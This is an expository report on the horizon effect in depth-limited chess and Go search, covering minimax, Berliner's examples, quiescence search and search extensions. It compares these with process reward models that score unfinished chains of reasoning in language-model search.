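# The horizon effect in game search and in reward models that score unfinished reasoning

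## Scoring a game or a chain of reasoning before it ends

The horizon effect is an error made by programs that look ahead a limited distance before they choose. Such a program scores the situation where its search stops and acts on that score, missing an event just beyond that point that will change the outcome. The computer scientist Hans Berliner named the effect in 1973 in a study of chess programs. Many systems that use large language models have a related problem. They score unfinished solutions to decide which ones to continue, but a solution with no visible fault halfway through may still end in a wrong answer.

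In both settings, there are far too many continuations for the system to follow each one to its end, so it chooses using a numerical estimate of the outcome. Chess is the older case and the easier one to work through by hand.

### The game tree and the depth limit

A game tree starts from the current position, its root. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, each reply branches again, and so on down to the leaves, where the game is over. One move by one player is a ply. (Chess players usually count White's move and Black's reply as one move, or two plies.) In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon estimated the size of this tree for chess. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need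 more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

A program that could search every line of play to its end would not need to judge unfinished positions, because it could work backwards from the wins, draws and losses to find the best move. A real program stops at a chosen depth, called the horizon, and scores the positions there. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes these positions as artificial leaves because the search treats them as ends although the game would go on. Each score is a static evaluation, which means the program computes it from the position without playing any moves forward.

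### Shannon's formula

Shannon gave an example of a static evaluation. For a position P, seen from White's side, it amounts to this:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Δ means White's number minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are harder to defend, and M is mobility, the number of legal moves a side has. If White is a rook ahead, Black has two extra pawns and White has ten more legal moves, the score is 5 − 2 + 1 = +4. The king's weight is 200 only so that checkmate outweighs everything else. Shannon called the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates and offered the formula "only for illustrative purposes", but the design lasted, and Plaat gives a weighted sum of features as the general form of a hand-built evaluation function.

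The dots at the end of the formula stand for further terms. Shannon's appendix lists candidates, including passed pawns, rooks on open files, control of the centre and attacks on the squares around the king. Shannon deliberately left out forks, discovered checks and pins by a piece of lower value. He wanted the formula to measure advantages that last beyond the depth of the search, and the search to handle sudden tactical blows by playing out the moves. This division is sensible, but neither part accounts for a blow that falls just after the last move of the search.

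When White captures Black's queen in an exchange of queens, Shannon's scoring formula briefly puts White nine points ahead, even though Black is about to recapture. Shannon recognized this problem and concluded that the formula applies only in relatively quiescent (quiet) positions, where the score is unlikely to change sharply in the next few moves. He also sketched a stability test that anticipated quiescence search.

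### Minimax by hand

The program uses a rule called minimax to choose a move at the root from the scores at the horizon. White wants the highest score and Black the lowest, so the program gives each of White's moves the score of Black's best reply, then picks the move with the highest result. In the example below, White considers two moves in a level position, and Black has two replies to each. The scores use Shannon's weights and ignore mobility.

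| White's move | Black's reply | Score for White |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes a pawn that a knight defends | Knight takes queen | 1 − 9 = −8 |
| Queen takes a pawn that a knight defends | King steps aside | +1 |
| Rook moves to an open file | Bishop retreats | 0 |
| Rook moves to an open file | Pawn advances and leaves its neighbour backward | +0.5 |

Black's best answer to the queen's capture is worth −8, and the best answer to the rook move is worth 0, so White plays the rook move.

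If the program searches only one ply, it scores the two positions right after White's move. It finds +1 for the capture and 0 for the rook move, so it captures and gives away its queen for a pawn. The +1 is an accurate count of the pieces on the board at that moment, but the recapture is one ply past the horizon.

Searching a second ply corrects the error in this position, but the same error can occur at the new limit. *Giraffe* (2015), which describes a chess program that learned its evaluation, points out that every search depth has a horizon. Searching deeper also takes much more computation. With w moves in every position, a search of d plies has about w to the power d leaves. Shannon estimated that searching three moves for each side takes about 10⁹ evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at one evaluation per microsecond. Plaat notes that the repeated maximising in minimax tends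 to make errors in the scores worse, so a deeper search can in principle give a less reliable result, though this rarely happens in practice.

### Chains of reasoning as a tree

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Given a mathematics problem, the model typically writes a chain of reasoning, which is a series of steps, often one per line, that leads to a final answer. The part written so far is called a prefix. The policy is whatever chooses the next move, step or token, which here is the language model. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) describe this in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The prefix is the state, the next step is the action, and adding the step to the prefix gives the next state.

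This again forms a tree, with the question at the root and complete responses at the leaves, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses reasoning systems this way. Unlike a chess tree, this tree has no opponent, so nothing in it corresponds to Black's minimising. There are too many possible next steps to list, so the system samples a few. Each step also takes more computation. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) contrasts the open-ended text that a language model must generate for every branch with the transitions in classical search, which take little computation.

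The scores come from reward models, which are usually language models trained to output a number instead of prose. An outcome reward model takes in the question and a complete response and outputs one number, an estimate of whether the response is correct. A process reward model (PRM) takes in the question and the steps so far and outputs a number for each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main uses for PRMs, guiding a system while it answers and supplying rewards while it trains. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) place a marker after every step and read a score at each marker. Because the model processes text from left to right, the score at step four depends only on the question and the first four steps, even if the rest of the solution is already in the input. The score is therefore like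 a static evaluation in chess, which rates a position without searching the moves that follow.

A system can look past the end of a prefix by sampling rollouts, which are continuations that run until the game or reasoning ends. If six of eight rollouts reach the right answer, the estimated success rate is 0.75.

Best-of-N selection samples N complete responses, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score. Beam search scores responses before they are complete. It keeps a fixed number of prefixes, say four, and samples several next steps for each. It then scores all the extended prefixes, keeps the best four, discards the rest, and repeats this until the responses are complete. Joo and Klabjan observe that if each prefix gets only one next step, beam search has nothing to discard and becomes best-of-N. Otherwise, an inaccurate score does more lasting damage in beam search. Hariri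 and colleagues note that once the search has discarded every prefix that leads to a correct response, no later computation can recover that response.

### What a prefix score can mean

In chess, everyone agrees that a position's score stands in for the result of the game. The score of an unfinished chain of reasoning could stand in for at least three different things, and researchers use the name "process reward model" for more than one of them.

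A score can measure whether the prefix is *correct so far*. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Every prefix that includes such a step counts as erroneous. This judgement depends only on the text already written, not on who writes the rest.

A score can also say how likely the prefix is *to end well under this policy*. This is the value function, the expected final result from a given state if a stated policy continues from there. When the result is simply right or wrong, the value of a prefix z under a policy π is a probability:

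V(z) = Pr(final answer is correct, given the question and z, if π writes the rest)

A score can instead estimate how likely the prefix is to end well under the best continuation. Joo and Klabjan call a prefix viable if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, use a related but graded measure, the probability of success under an ideal policy.

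A small multiplication problem shows how these differ. Suppose a weak language model has to work out 48 × 25, which is 1,200, and the system can keep only one of two prefixes. Prefix A adds 25s one at a time and has reached 75. Every line is right, but 45 additions remain and the model often loses count, so only three rollouts in ten end at 1,200. Prefix B starts from 50 × 25 = 1,250, then says that the two surplus 25s make 40, when they make 50. In seven rollouts out of ten, the model corrects the error in the next line and gets 1,200. In the other three, it answers 1,210.

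| | Correct so far | Success rate under this policy | Some continuation reaches 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix A | yes | 0.3 | yes |
| Prefix B | no | 0.7 | yes |

Correctness so far favours A. Value under the policy favours B. Viability cannot separate them.

The figures in this example are invented, but researchers have described each of the disagreements in real systems. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, report that rollouts give high scores to wrong steps when the model later corrects itself, and low scores to right steps when it later fails. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) reports an experiment that cut failed answers off just before the first detected error and sampled 32 new continuations from each remaining prefix. Some of these reached the correct answer, so an answer's failure does not show that its beginning was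 bad. The value also changes with the policy. Setlur and colleagues point out that a very strong model can succeed from good and bad steps alike, in which case its success rate is almost no guide to the quality of the step. With such a model, both prefixes of the sum above might score 1.0, even though B contains a slip.

Xie and colleagues treat these disagreements as noise, because they think the correctness of a step should not depend on which model continues from it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also reserves the name PRM for models that judge the current step, and calls a model that predicts eventual success a value model. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) adopt the step-by-step meaning but acknowledge that others use the term for something closer to a value function. Li, Huang and colleagues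 use it in that second sense. The difference often comes from the training labels, which may be based on human judgements of steps or on counts of successful rollouts.

The right meaning depends on how the system uses the score. Hariri and colleagues show that if a system must commit to one prefix and return one completion of it, the best score is the value under the policy that will write that completion. By that reasoning, the system should keep prefix B despite its mistake. Someone looking for the faulty line in a solution needs a score for correctness so far. Discarding a prefix safely requires a stricter check, one that fails only when no continuation can succeed. Learned reward models generally do not offer that guarantee.

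Viability is also a weaker property in text than in chess. A chess player can't take back the loss of a queen, but a writer can retract a mistake in a chain of reasoning and start again, so nearly every prefix has some correct continuation if there is room left to write. Chess has a similar gap between ideal and actual play. Under perfect play a position has only three possible values, but Shannon thought f(P) should have many more, because in practice a player who is a queen ahead wins easily while one who is a pawn ahead may struggle.

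The rest of this report is about when an early score misleads the choice that depends on it. In the one-ply search, the cause was clear because a single reply overturned an accurate count. The cause is harder to tell with a reasoning chain. A prefix that scores well and then fails may have contained a hidden error, or it may have been sound and the model made a mistake afterwards. The score may also have accurately measured something other than what the search needed.

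## How a depth limit makes a program delay losses and rush gains

Hans Berliner, a former world champion of correspondence chess, named the horizon effect while working on his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. Chess programs had made almost no progress since 1968. The best ones searched about five plies and played slightly below the level of the median tournament player. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) argued that extending such programs could not produce a master-level player, partly because the static evaluation and the rule for stopping the search interact to produce unpredictable errors. A later version of the paper became the first chapter of his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), which works through the effect in a series of positions.

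Other programmers had already encountered the horizon effect. Berliner lists observations going back to Christopher Strachey in 1952, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect* records that one programmer was calling it the "Ostrich Effect" in 1971. Berliner added an explanation of the cause and described a second form of the error that researchers had largely overlooked.

The program compares lines of play only by their static evaluations at the horizon, so for it, as Berliner puts it, "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist".

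Most programs of the time searched in two stages. The first ran to the depth limit and could include any kind of move. The second continued past the limit with captures only, until no capture improved the score (a simple form of quiescence search). The program therefore counted a quiet threat, such as a pawn move that traps a piece, if it fell in the first stage, but missed it if it fell in the second. Berliner noticed that a program can shift a threat from the first stage to the second by playing something else first.

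### Paying to postpone a loss

Berliner called the first form the negative horizon effect. For a simple example, take a program with no capture stage. Suppose it is playing White and is bound to lose a queen, worth 9, and its search finds the capture just inside the depth limit. White can first give up a rook, worth 5, which Black must spend a move taking. This delays the capture of the queen by two plies, past the horizon. The search scores the rook sacrifice at −5 and every other move at −9, so the program gives up the rook. Black takes the rook and then the queen, so the true result is −14.

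A capture stage would correct this example if Black's pieces already attacked the queen at the cut-off. It does not help when Black needs a quiet move first, as in Berliner's best-known position. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), first printed in German in 1983, gives the moves in modern notation. A capital letter stands for the piece (B for bishop, R for rook, N for knight, K for king), a move with no capital is a pawn move, x means a capture, and three dots after the number mark a move by Black.

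White's bishop stands on a4, where a black pawn on b5 attacks it. It can retreat to b3, but then Black advances a pawn from c5 to c4 and attacks it again. The bishop now has no safe square. The best White can do is take the pawn on c4 and let Black recapture, which loses a bishop for a pawn, or 2 points by Shannon's weights. A program that searches three plies and then looks only at captures compares lines such as these:

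| Three plies of regular search | What the program counts | Score for White |
|---|---|---|
| 1.Bb3 c4 2.Bxc4 | A pawn won, then the bishop lost to 2...bxc4 | +1 − 3 = −2 |
| 1.e5 bxa4 2.exf6 | A bishop lost and a knight won | −3 + 3 = 0 |
| 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 | A pawn lost, and no capture that wins the bishop | −1 |

The first line is accurate. In the other two, White pushes a pawn to e5, attacking a knight on f6. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black does better to capture the pawn. Minimax therefore gives 1.e5 a score of −1, and the program plays it because −1 is better than −2.

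The pawn move does nothing for the bishop and only uses up two plies. In the first line, the bishop retreats on ply 1 and Black plays c4 on ply 2. After 1.e5 dxe5, the bishop retreats on ply 3, so c4 would come on ply 4, where the program considers only captures. Since c4 is not a capture, the program never examines it and scores the line at −1 instead of −3.

After 1.e5 dxe5 the program searches three plies from the new position and finds the threat again. Berliner expected the next diversion to be 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, which gives up a rook for Black's bishop and again puts c4 just beyond the search depth. By Shannon's weights this loses 2 points, the same as losing the bishop for a pawn, but a program that values a bishop at slightly more than three pawns will prefer the sacrifice. Black then plays c4 anyway. White has lost 5 points in all and could have lost only 2 by accepting the loss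 of the bishop on the first move.

Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a large lead into a hopeless position. Lecture notes from UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describe the same "tailspin" with a trapped knight. The program gives up one pawn after another to delay the knight's capture, until the lost pawns are worth more than the knight, and then it loses the knight too.

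The effect can survive a much longer search. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) shows a position, based on a study by Hermann Kaindl, in which White's bishop attacks Black's queen along the long diagonal. The queen can't leave the diagonal because its own king stands behind it. Black can block the bishop with four pawns, one after another, and the bishop can take each one. This takes eight plies, so an eight-ply search may count four lost pawns and a queen that is still on the board. Black would lose 6 points by trading the queen for the bishop at once, but 10 by making the same trade after losing the four pawns. Marsland reported that programs with better-informed capture stages were less affected, but that every program still showed the effect.

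### Taking a gain too early

In the second form, the positive horizon effect, a program may take a gain immediately when it could have had a better version later, or it may arrange its moves so that the search stops while it still holds a gain it cannot keep. Berliner gives three examples.

In the first example, a program searches five plies ahead for a way to improve White's position. A knight on the central square e5 would score well, but if it goes there at once, Black can drive it back. The program finds that reply and rejects the move. It then finds a line in which White exchanges a pair of pawns and then a pair of rooks, which takes four plies, and the knight reaches e5 on the fifth. Black's reply would come on the sixth ply, beyond the search limit, so the program scores the knight as if it could stay there and begins the exchanges. After Black's next move, the search reaches one move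 further and the gain disappears from the score, but White cannot undo the pawn exchange.

In the second example, the outcome depends on the order of two moves. White can capture a pawn to open the h-file, the column at the edge of the board, and then put a rook on it. A rook is strong on a file with no pawns in its way. A three-ply search finds the pawn capture, Black's recapture and the rook's move to h1, and gives White credit for controlling the file. But on the next ply Black can move a rook to h8, which removes most of the advantage.

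White should move the rook first. Black can't stop White from opening the file later, so White has time to bring up the second rook. Human players follow the rule that a file should stay closed until they are ready to use it. The program rejects the rook move because its search finds that Black replies with a rook to h8, the pawns are exchanged, and both sides then contest the file. Yet opening the file first leads to the same position after four plies. It gets a better score only because the search stops before Black's rook arrives.

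In the third example White has a bishop, a knight and a pawn two squares from promotion, and Black has a knight. A three-ply search finds that White can push the pawn. Black must then give up the knight for it or let White make a queen, so White wins a knight for a pawn, a gain of 2 points. But White is left to force checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. A slower plan starts with two bishop moves that Black cannot prevent, after which White can promote the pawn without letting Black trade the knight for it. Replacing the pawn with a queen gains 8 points, but the promotion comes after the third ply, so the search doesn't count it. Berliner thought that a program should treat such a pawn as a secure asset and survey the ways of using it before choosing one.

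The two forms overlap. Berliner's definition of the negative effect includes making an unachievable result look achievable, which also describes the knight on e5. Checking whether the winning score was false helps separate the cases. It was false with the trapped bishop and the central knight, because one more move by Black overturns it. With the passed pawn, the program's estimate of 2 points was right, but the program mistakenly treated a small gain inside the horizon as the best one available. Berliner did not blame the search for this, and noted that even five plies would not have found the better plan. The program needed some general knowledge, for example that White could attack the black knight.

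### Why a wrong score needs a choice to do damage

If a program scored every move 3 points too high, it would still choose the same moves. Errors do harm when they differ between moves, because the program plays the line with the highest score. In the bishop position, the search scores 1.Bb3 correctly but overrates 1.e5 because that move gains time, so 1.e5 gets the highest score. A line that the program underrates by the same amount goes unplayed. Comparing more lines also gives the program more chances to find one that it overrates.

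On Black's turns, minimax does the opposite and takes the lowest score for White, so it favours errors that make Black's position look better than it is. The program may then avoid a good plan because its search finds Black a defence that only postpones defeat. According to Berliner, programs threw away winning positions largely because they maximised whatever the evaluation detected inside the horizon.

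Some chess programmers use the term only when this selection is obvious. In the TalkChess forum thread *Horizon effect*, Nordlandia asked for a present-day example, and another user posted a position. Muller answered that in the classical effect an engine makes pointless sacrifices to push an unavoidable loss over the horizon, but in this position the bad result was so far away that the engine needed no sacrifice to hide it. This usage is narrower than Berliner's, which also covers rushed gains, but it separates two failures that look alike from outside: missing a distant event whatever the program plays, and choosing a move because it hides a nearby event.

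A person who understands the second failure can provoke it. In 1983 Friedel tried test positions on commercial chess computers. In one, White has a king and a bishop, while Black has a knight trapped in the corner on h1 and pawns ready to advance. White loses by making the obvious move of taking the knight, because Black's king then comes to the centre and the pawns win.

Against the CC Sensory 9, a popular machine of the time, on its third level, Friedel instead played 1.Kf3, moving his king away from the knight. Black could still have won by bringing its king forward. But the computer's search now found that White's king could return to g2 and attack the knight, and that sacrificing a pawn would push the capture past the horizon. It played 1...c4. White took the pawn with the bishop, and Black then moved its king forward. This was a good move, but the computer had apparently chosen it because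 it also delayed the loss of the knight. White withdrew the bishop to g8, the computer gave up another pawn with 3...b3, and after White took it the game was a draw.

The king's detour was essential. Friedel explains that if the king had stayed on g2, the search would have found too quickly that the knight was lost in any case, and the computer would have ignored the knight and won. The knight's capture had to fall within the search's depth limit, but late enough that a pawn sacrifice could push it past that limit.

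In another of Friedel's positions, which involved no trick, Black could win easily by giving up a rook, but many programs of the period sacrificed four pawns in succession to save it and drew. These examples use chosen positions and do not measure how often such errors occurred in ordinary games. They do show that machines on sale ten years after Berliner's paper still had the fault, and that an opponent could steer a game towards it.

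### Why a deeper search does not remove the effect

One early remedy was to search the best line a little further. Whenever Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a new best line, it searched two more plies from the end of that line to see whether the reason for preferring it still held. A group at Northwestern University used the same method. This method works in the bishop position because the extra plies after 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 include Black's c4. The captures that follow show that the bishop is lost, so the program rejects the line.

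The extension detects only threats that the opponent can carry out in one move. If Black needs two quiet moves to trap the bishop, the line still looks safe two plies later. Berliner thought few programmers had noticed this because their programs played too weakly for two-move threats to matter much. He printed a position that doubters could try on their own programs.

The same reasoning applies to the depth of the whole search. Suppose that an unavoidable loss would show up at ply *k* and that the search runs for *d* plies. Each diversion, together with the opponent's answer, adds two plies. A program can therefore hide the loss with *m* diversions if

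k + 2m > d

The program prefers to delay a loss only while the diversions give up less material than the loss itself. In the bishop position, Black's c4 comes at ply 2, so one diversion is enough to hide it from a three-ply search, and the smallest sacrifice that works is a pawn. A five-ply search requires two diversions. Giving up the pawn and exchanging a rook for a bishop loses 3 points in total, more than the 2 that White loses without delaying, so the program accepts the loss unless White has a pair of diversions that gives up less. Searching deeper fixes this case, but it helps less when the threatened piece is valuable and each diversion gives up little. In Kaindl's position, the four pawns given up were still worth less than the queen. Berliner remarked that it is fairly easy to construct an example for any given depth.

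Berliner also estimated that searching two plies deeper multiplied the time a program needed by about 20. He concluded that no fixed limit could be right and that the decision to stop should depend on the position, because the problem comes from scoring a feature of the position while one side can still force a noticeable change in it without any compensating change elsewhere. He accepted that a real program would still need some maximum depth or time and would make some errors of judgement, but he expected these to be far smaller.

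The argument about the effect has held up better than the prediction about playing strength. Marsland recounts that the program Belle, helped by special hardware, earned a US Master rating in 1983, and calls its success perhaps the best evidence that deeper search can more than make up for a lack of chess knowledge. So programs could become masters while still suffering from the horizon effect. But in a 1998 exchange preserved on the Chessprogramming wiki, the programmer Amir Ban argued that horizon effects usually limited a program's strength more than its search depth did, and that searching deeper was generally a poor way to reduce the damage.

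In the board game Go, a common pattern called a ladder can delay the loss of a group until its stones have crossed the whole board. Players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. A ladder starts when the attacker leaves a group with only one empty point next to it. The defender adds a stone there, which gives the group two empty points, and the attacker fills one of them, so the group is again one move from capture. These two moves repeat in a zigzag until the group reaches the edge of the board, where it cannot extend any further and the attacker captures all of it.

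In a Go ladder, a search with a depth limit can stop just after the defender adds a stone, when the group is briefly out of danger, and score the group as saved. On the next turn it can make the same mistake again, with one more stone at stake. Reading a ladder to its end can take 50 moves or more, but even amateurs manage it because nearly every move is forced. A program also cannot assume that the defender will lose, because another of the defender's stones far away on the diagonal path can rescue the group.

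Delay also lowers the score less here than in chess. Each diversion in the bishop position gave up material, which lowered the score, so after enough sacrifices the program would have done better to accept the loss it was delaying. In a ladder, the added stones are still on the board when the search stops, so the score doesn't reflect their loss until the attacker captures them all.

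## Quiescence search: waiting for a stable position before scoring

A program can avoid many horizon errors by waiting until the pieces stop capturing each other before it scores a position. Shannon proposed this in 1950, some years before anyone had a complete chess program running, and warned that the evaluation function f(P) is meaningless in the middle of an exchange.

To decide when a line had gone far enough, Shannon defined a second function, g(P), which equals 1 if a position is unstable and 0 if it is roughly stable. A position is unstable if a piece attacks a more valuable one, or if a piece has more attackers than defenders. Some checks also make a position unstable. The program follows each line until g(P) = 0, but it always searches at least two moves and never more than about ten. Shannon normally counted a turn by each side as one move, so these limits are about four and twenty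 plies.

Shannon called the definition crude. It would work in Kaindl's position, where a bishop attacks a queen that cannot escape. The bishop is worth less than the queen, so g(P) = 1 and the search continues. The definition would not help with Berliner's trapped bishop if the line stopped just after the bishop retreats to b3. No pawn attacks the bishop until Black plays c4, so the function does not detect the danger.

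Alan Turing published a similar rule in 1953. In *The Historical Development of Computer Chess and its Impact on Artificial Intelligence*, Heath and Allum summarise his rule as evaluating only "dead" positions, which have no outstanding captures. They add that most chess programs search until they reach such a position.

Shannon also wanted the search to narrow gradually. A third function would rate each move, with high values for checks, captures and attacks, and the minimum rating for a move to be searched would rise with depth. Most later programs instead switched abruptly to captures at the depth limit. This created the boundary beyond which Berliner saw programs postpone losses.

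### The algorithm step by step

Quiescence search relies on alpha-beta pruning, a way of skipping moves that cannot affect the choice at the root. Suppose White has already found a move worth 0 and is now examining a second one. If Black's first reply leaves White at −6, the program can drop the second move without looking at Black's other replies, because they could only lower that move's value for White. Programmers call this a cut-off.

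The program keeps two numbers as it searches. Alpha is the score that the side to move can already get elsewhere in the tree. Beta is the score at which the opponent would avoid the position, having something better earlier on. The method finds the same move as a full minimax search, or one of equal value, and it can save a great deal of work. With W moves in every position and a depth of D plies, Marsland gives the smallest possible number of end positions as

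W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding D/2 up and down. For 35 moves and six plies, this is about 86,000 positions instead of 1.8 billion. A program gets close to that figure only if it usually tries the best move first.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Quiescence* describes the standard routine. The main search calls it at the depth limit and passes it alpha and beta. All scores are from the point of view of the side to move.

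1. Calculate the static evaluation. This is the stand-pat score, after the poker term for playing a hand without drawing cards.
2. If the stand-pat score is at least beta, stop and return beta.
3. If the stand-pat score is higher than alpha, raise alpha to match it. From now on, a capture matters only if it does better than standing pat.
4. Make one of the available captures and run the same routine for the opponent. Because the opponent's gain is this side's loss, alpha and beta change places and change sign, and so does the score that comes back.
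5. Take the capture back. If its score is at least beta, stop and return beta. If it is only higher than alpha, raise alpha to match it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the other captures, then return alpha.

The routine has no depth limit of its own, but it must end because each capture removes a piece and there are finitely many pieces on the board.

In this example, material is level and White's queen can capture a knight defended by a pawn. There are no other captures. The table gives every score from White's side, using Shannon's weights.

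| Position | To move | Score if that side stands pat | Score after the only capture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the queen takes the knight | White | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| After the queen takes the knight | Black | +3 | −6 | −6 |
| After the pawn takes the queen | White | −6 | none | −6 |

If the main search stops just after the queen takes the knight, a static evaluation gives White +3. The quiescence search lets Black reply. Black could stand pat and leave White three points ahead, but taking the queen puts White six points behind. The routine therefore returns −6, and the program rejects taking the knight.

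If the main search stops one ply earlier, White can choose between standing pat at 0 and capturing for −6, and the routine returns 0. Without the stand-pat score, the routine would force White to capture and would score this level position at −6. *Quiescence Searching* (Robinson, 1995) describes the procedure as a dynamic evaluation function, in which each side either accepts the current score or tries to improve on it by tactics.

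### What standing pat assumes

The stand-pat score is supposed to be a lower bound on what the side to move can achieve. The routine has not examined the quiet moves, so the bound relies on the assumption that at least one of them keeps the score at least as high as it is now. That assumption is usually safe in chess because having the move is normally an advantage.

One exception is zugzwang, a position in which every legal move makes things worse. It arises mostly in endgames, where a player who would be fine passing has to move a king or pawn away from where it is needed.

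A player in check may also have no satisfactory move, so programs that treat checks specially do not allow standing pat there and instead search every legal way out of the check. The Chessprogramming wiki gives a second reason not to stand pat: once the program has searched every move, there is no unexamined quiet move left that might be better.

The assumption can also fail without check or zugzwang. Marsland warns that stopping early based on the current score is risky when the side to move has two pieces under attack. If a black pawn attacks a bishop and a knight at once, White can usually save only one, but the stand-pat score counts both.

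Kaindl's position is another example. After White's bishop takes the fourth pawn, Black is to move with the queen still under attack. The routine compares standing pat, at four points down, with trading the queen for the bishop, at ten points down, and stands pat. But no quiet move saves the queen, so the supposed lower bound is six points too high.

Quiescence search fails differently in Berliner's bishop position. After White's bishop retreats to b3 at the horizon, it is Black's move and the stand-pat score is Black's one-pawn lead. The assumption holds here, because the quiet move c4 is better than standing pat. But the search never tries c4, so it uses a correct lower bound as the position's score.

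### Keeping the search affordable

Quiescence search typically accounts for 50% to 90% of the positions a program examines, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Each quiescence search is short, but the program runs one from every position at the depth limit, and there are very many of those positions.

Quiescence search takes far longer in some positions than in others. *Micro-Max 4*, which documents a small chess program, describes how a search of all captures can explode. The same captures can be played in many orders, so eight captures that don't interfere with each other can produce 40,320 sequences. Captures also make new captures possible. A queen that takes a defended pawn deep in enemy territory can go on taking pieces after any reply except the recapture, and if both queens do this they can nearly clear the board. Searching the recapture first prevents this, because it refutes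 the queen's capture immediately and the resulting cut-off removes the lines that would have followed.

Programs can also reject a capture before searching it. Static exchange evaluation calculates the result of a series of captures on a single square, usually assuming that each side captures with its least valuable piece first and stops when it would lose material by continuing. The program can do this from a list of attackers and defenders, without moving any pieces. In the example above, it gives 3 − 9 = −6, so the program skips the queen's capture. Marsland reports that some commercial programs managed well with direct calculations of this kind and no quiescence search.

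The calculation is quick because it ignores the rest of the board, and *Micro-Max 4* calls it quite unreliable for the same reason. Suppose a rook can take a pawn defended by a knight that cannot legally move because it shields its king from attack. The calculation gives 1 − 5 = −4, but the rook wins the pawn because the knight cannot recapture. An overloaded defender causes a similar error. If one black bishop is the only defender of two knights, and two white rooks each attack a different knight, the first capture appears to lose 2 points. But once the bishop has recaptured, the other rook can take the second knight, and White comes out 1 point ahead.

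Delta pruning skips captures that would gain too little to affect the search result. The program adds the value of the captured piece and a safety margin to the stand-pat score, and skips the capture if the total is below alpha. For example, if alpha is 0, the stand-pat score is −7 and the margin is 2, the total for capturing a knight worth 3 is −2, so the program doesn't search that capture.

Checks need a separate limit. Captures run out, but in most positions a player can give a long series of checks that gain nothing, so programs that include checks usually try them only in the first few plies of the quiescence search.

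Each of these shortcuts makes the search miss something. The version that Berliner criticised followed only captures and ignored forks and threats of checkmate. It also tested only whether material was stable, which is why a program could overrate the knight on e5. Berliner wanted programs to test every term of the evaluation for stability, which would have required searching many more kinds of move.

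Kaindl worked on this problem in the early 1980s, and Marsland describes the approach as a variable-depth search that limits itself. In 1991 Marsland still considered forks and mate threats a weakness of quiescence searches, and thought the best form of the search was still unclear. Ideally it would include pawns close to promotion and selected checks, but programs often examined these only in simple endgames.

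### Going deeper where a player has little choice

Another approach is to keep the quiescence search narrow and extend the main search where a line looks critical. The main search includes quiet moves, so it can find threats that a capture search misses.

The simplest rule is the check extension, in which the program does not count a reply to check towards the depth limit. A player in check has few legal moves, so the extra ply adds little work. Heath and Allum credit David Slate and Larry Atkin's program Chess 4.5 with establishing the standard design of the 1970s, in which a program searched to a fixed depth as fast as possible, extended checks at the depth limit and then looked only at captures.

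Singular extensions apply the same idea to any move that is much better than its alternatives. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions* traces them to a 1986 tournament game between the programs Bebe and Lachex. The game included a long sequence in which each side had only one good move at a time. Neither program detected that Bebe was lost until most of the sequence had been played. A discussion after the game gave Feng-hsiung Hsu the idea of extending such lines automatically.

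A program has to test whether a move is singular. Suppose one move scores +0.5 and must beat every other move by more than 1 point to count as singular. The program searches the other moves to a reduced depth, checking only whether any of them reaches −0.5. If none does, it searches the original move again to a greater depth. The test uses no chess knowledge and works for quiet moves as well as captures.

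There is also a theoretical argument for singular extensions. In his doctoral thesis, Günther Schrüfer studied game trees whose end positions score only as wins or losses. If too many positions depend on a single good move, searching every line to the same depth eventually gives worse results as the depth increases. To avoid this, the share of such positions must at least stay below 1/B, where B is the number of moves in a position, or about 3% with 36 moves. Singular extensions can be seen as a remedy because they put more of the search effort into lines that depend on one move.

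Researchers have disagreed about how much the extensions help. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) introduced them in the program ChipTest and argued that the extensions were the main reason it had won the 1987 North American championship. Many people attributed the win to ChipTest's speed instead.

According to a report later cited by a newsgroup user, Anantharaman himself found in 1990 that singular extensions only broke even, because testing for singular moves cancelled out the gains. Hyatt (1998), who wrote the program Cray Blitz, replied that the comparison used only sets of tactical problems. Beal and Smith (1995) tried several extension rules, separately and together, on a fixed set of positions and counted how many positions the program searched. Singular extensions helped a great deal when added to a plain fixed-depth search, but made things worse in a program that already extended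 checks and recaptures and used null moves.

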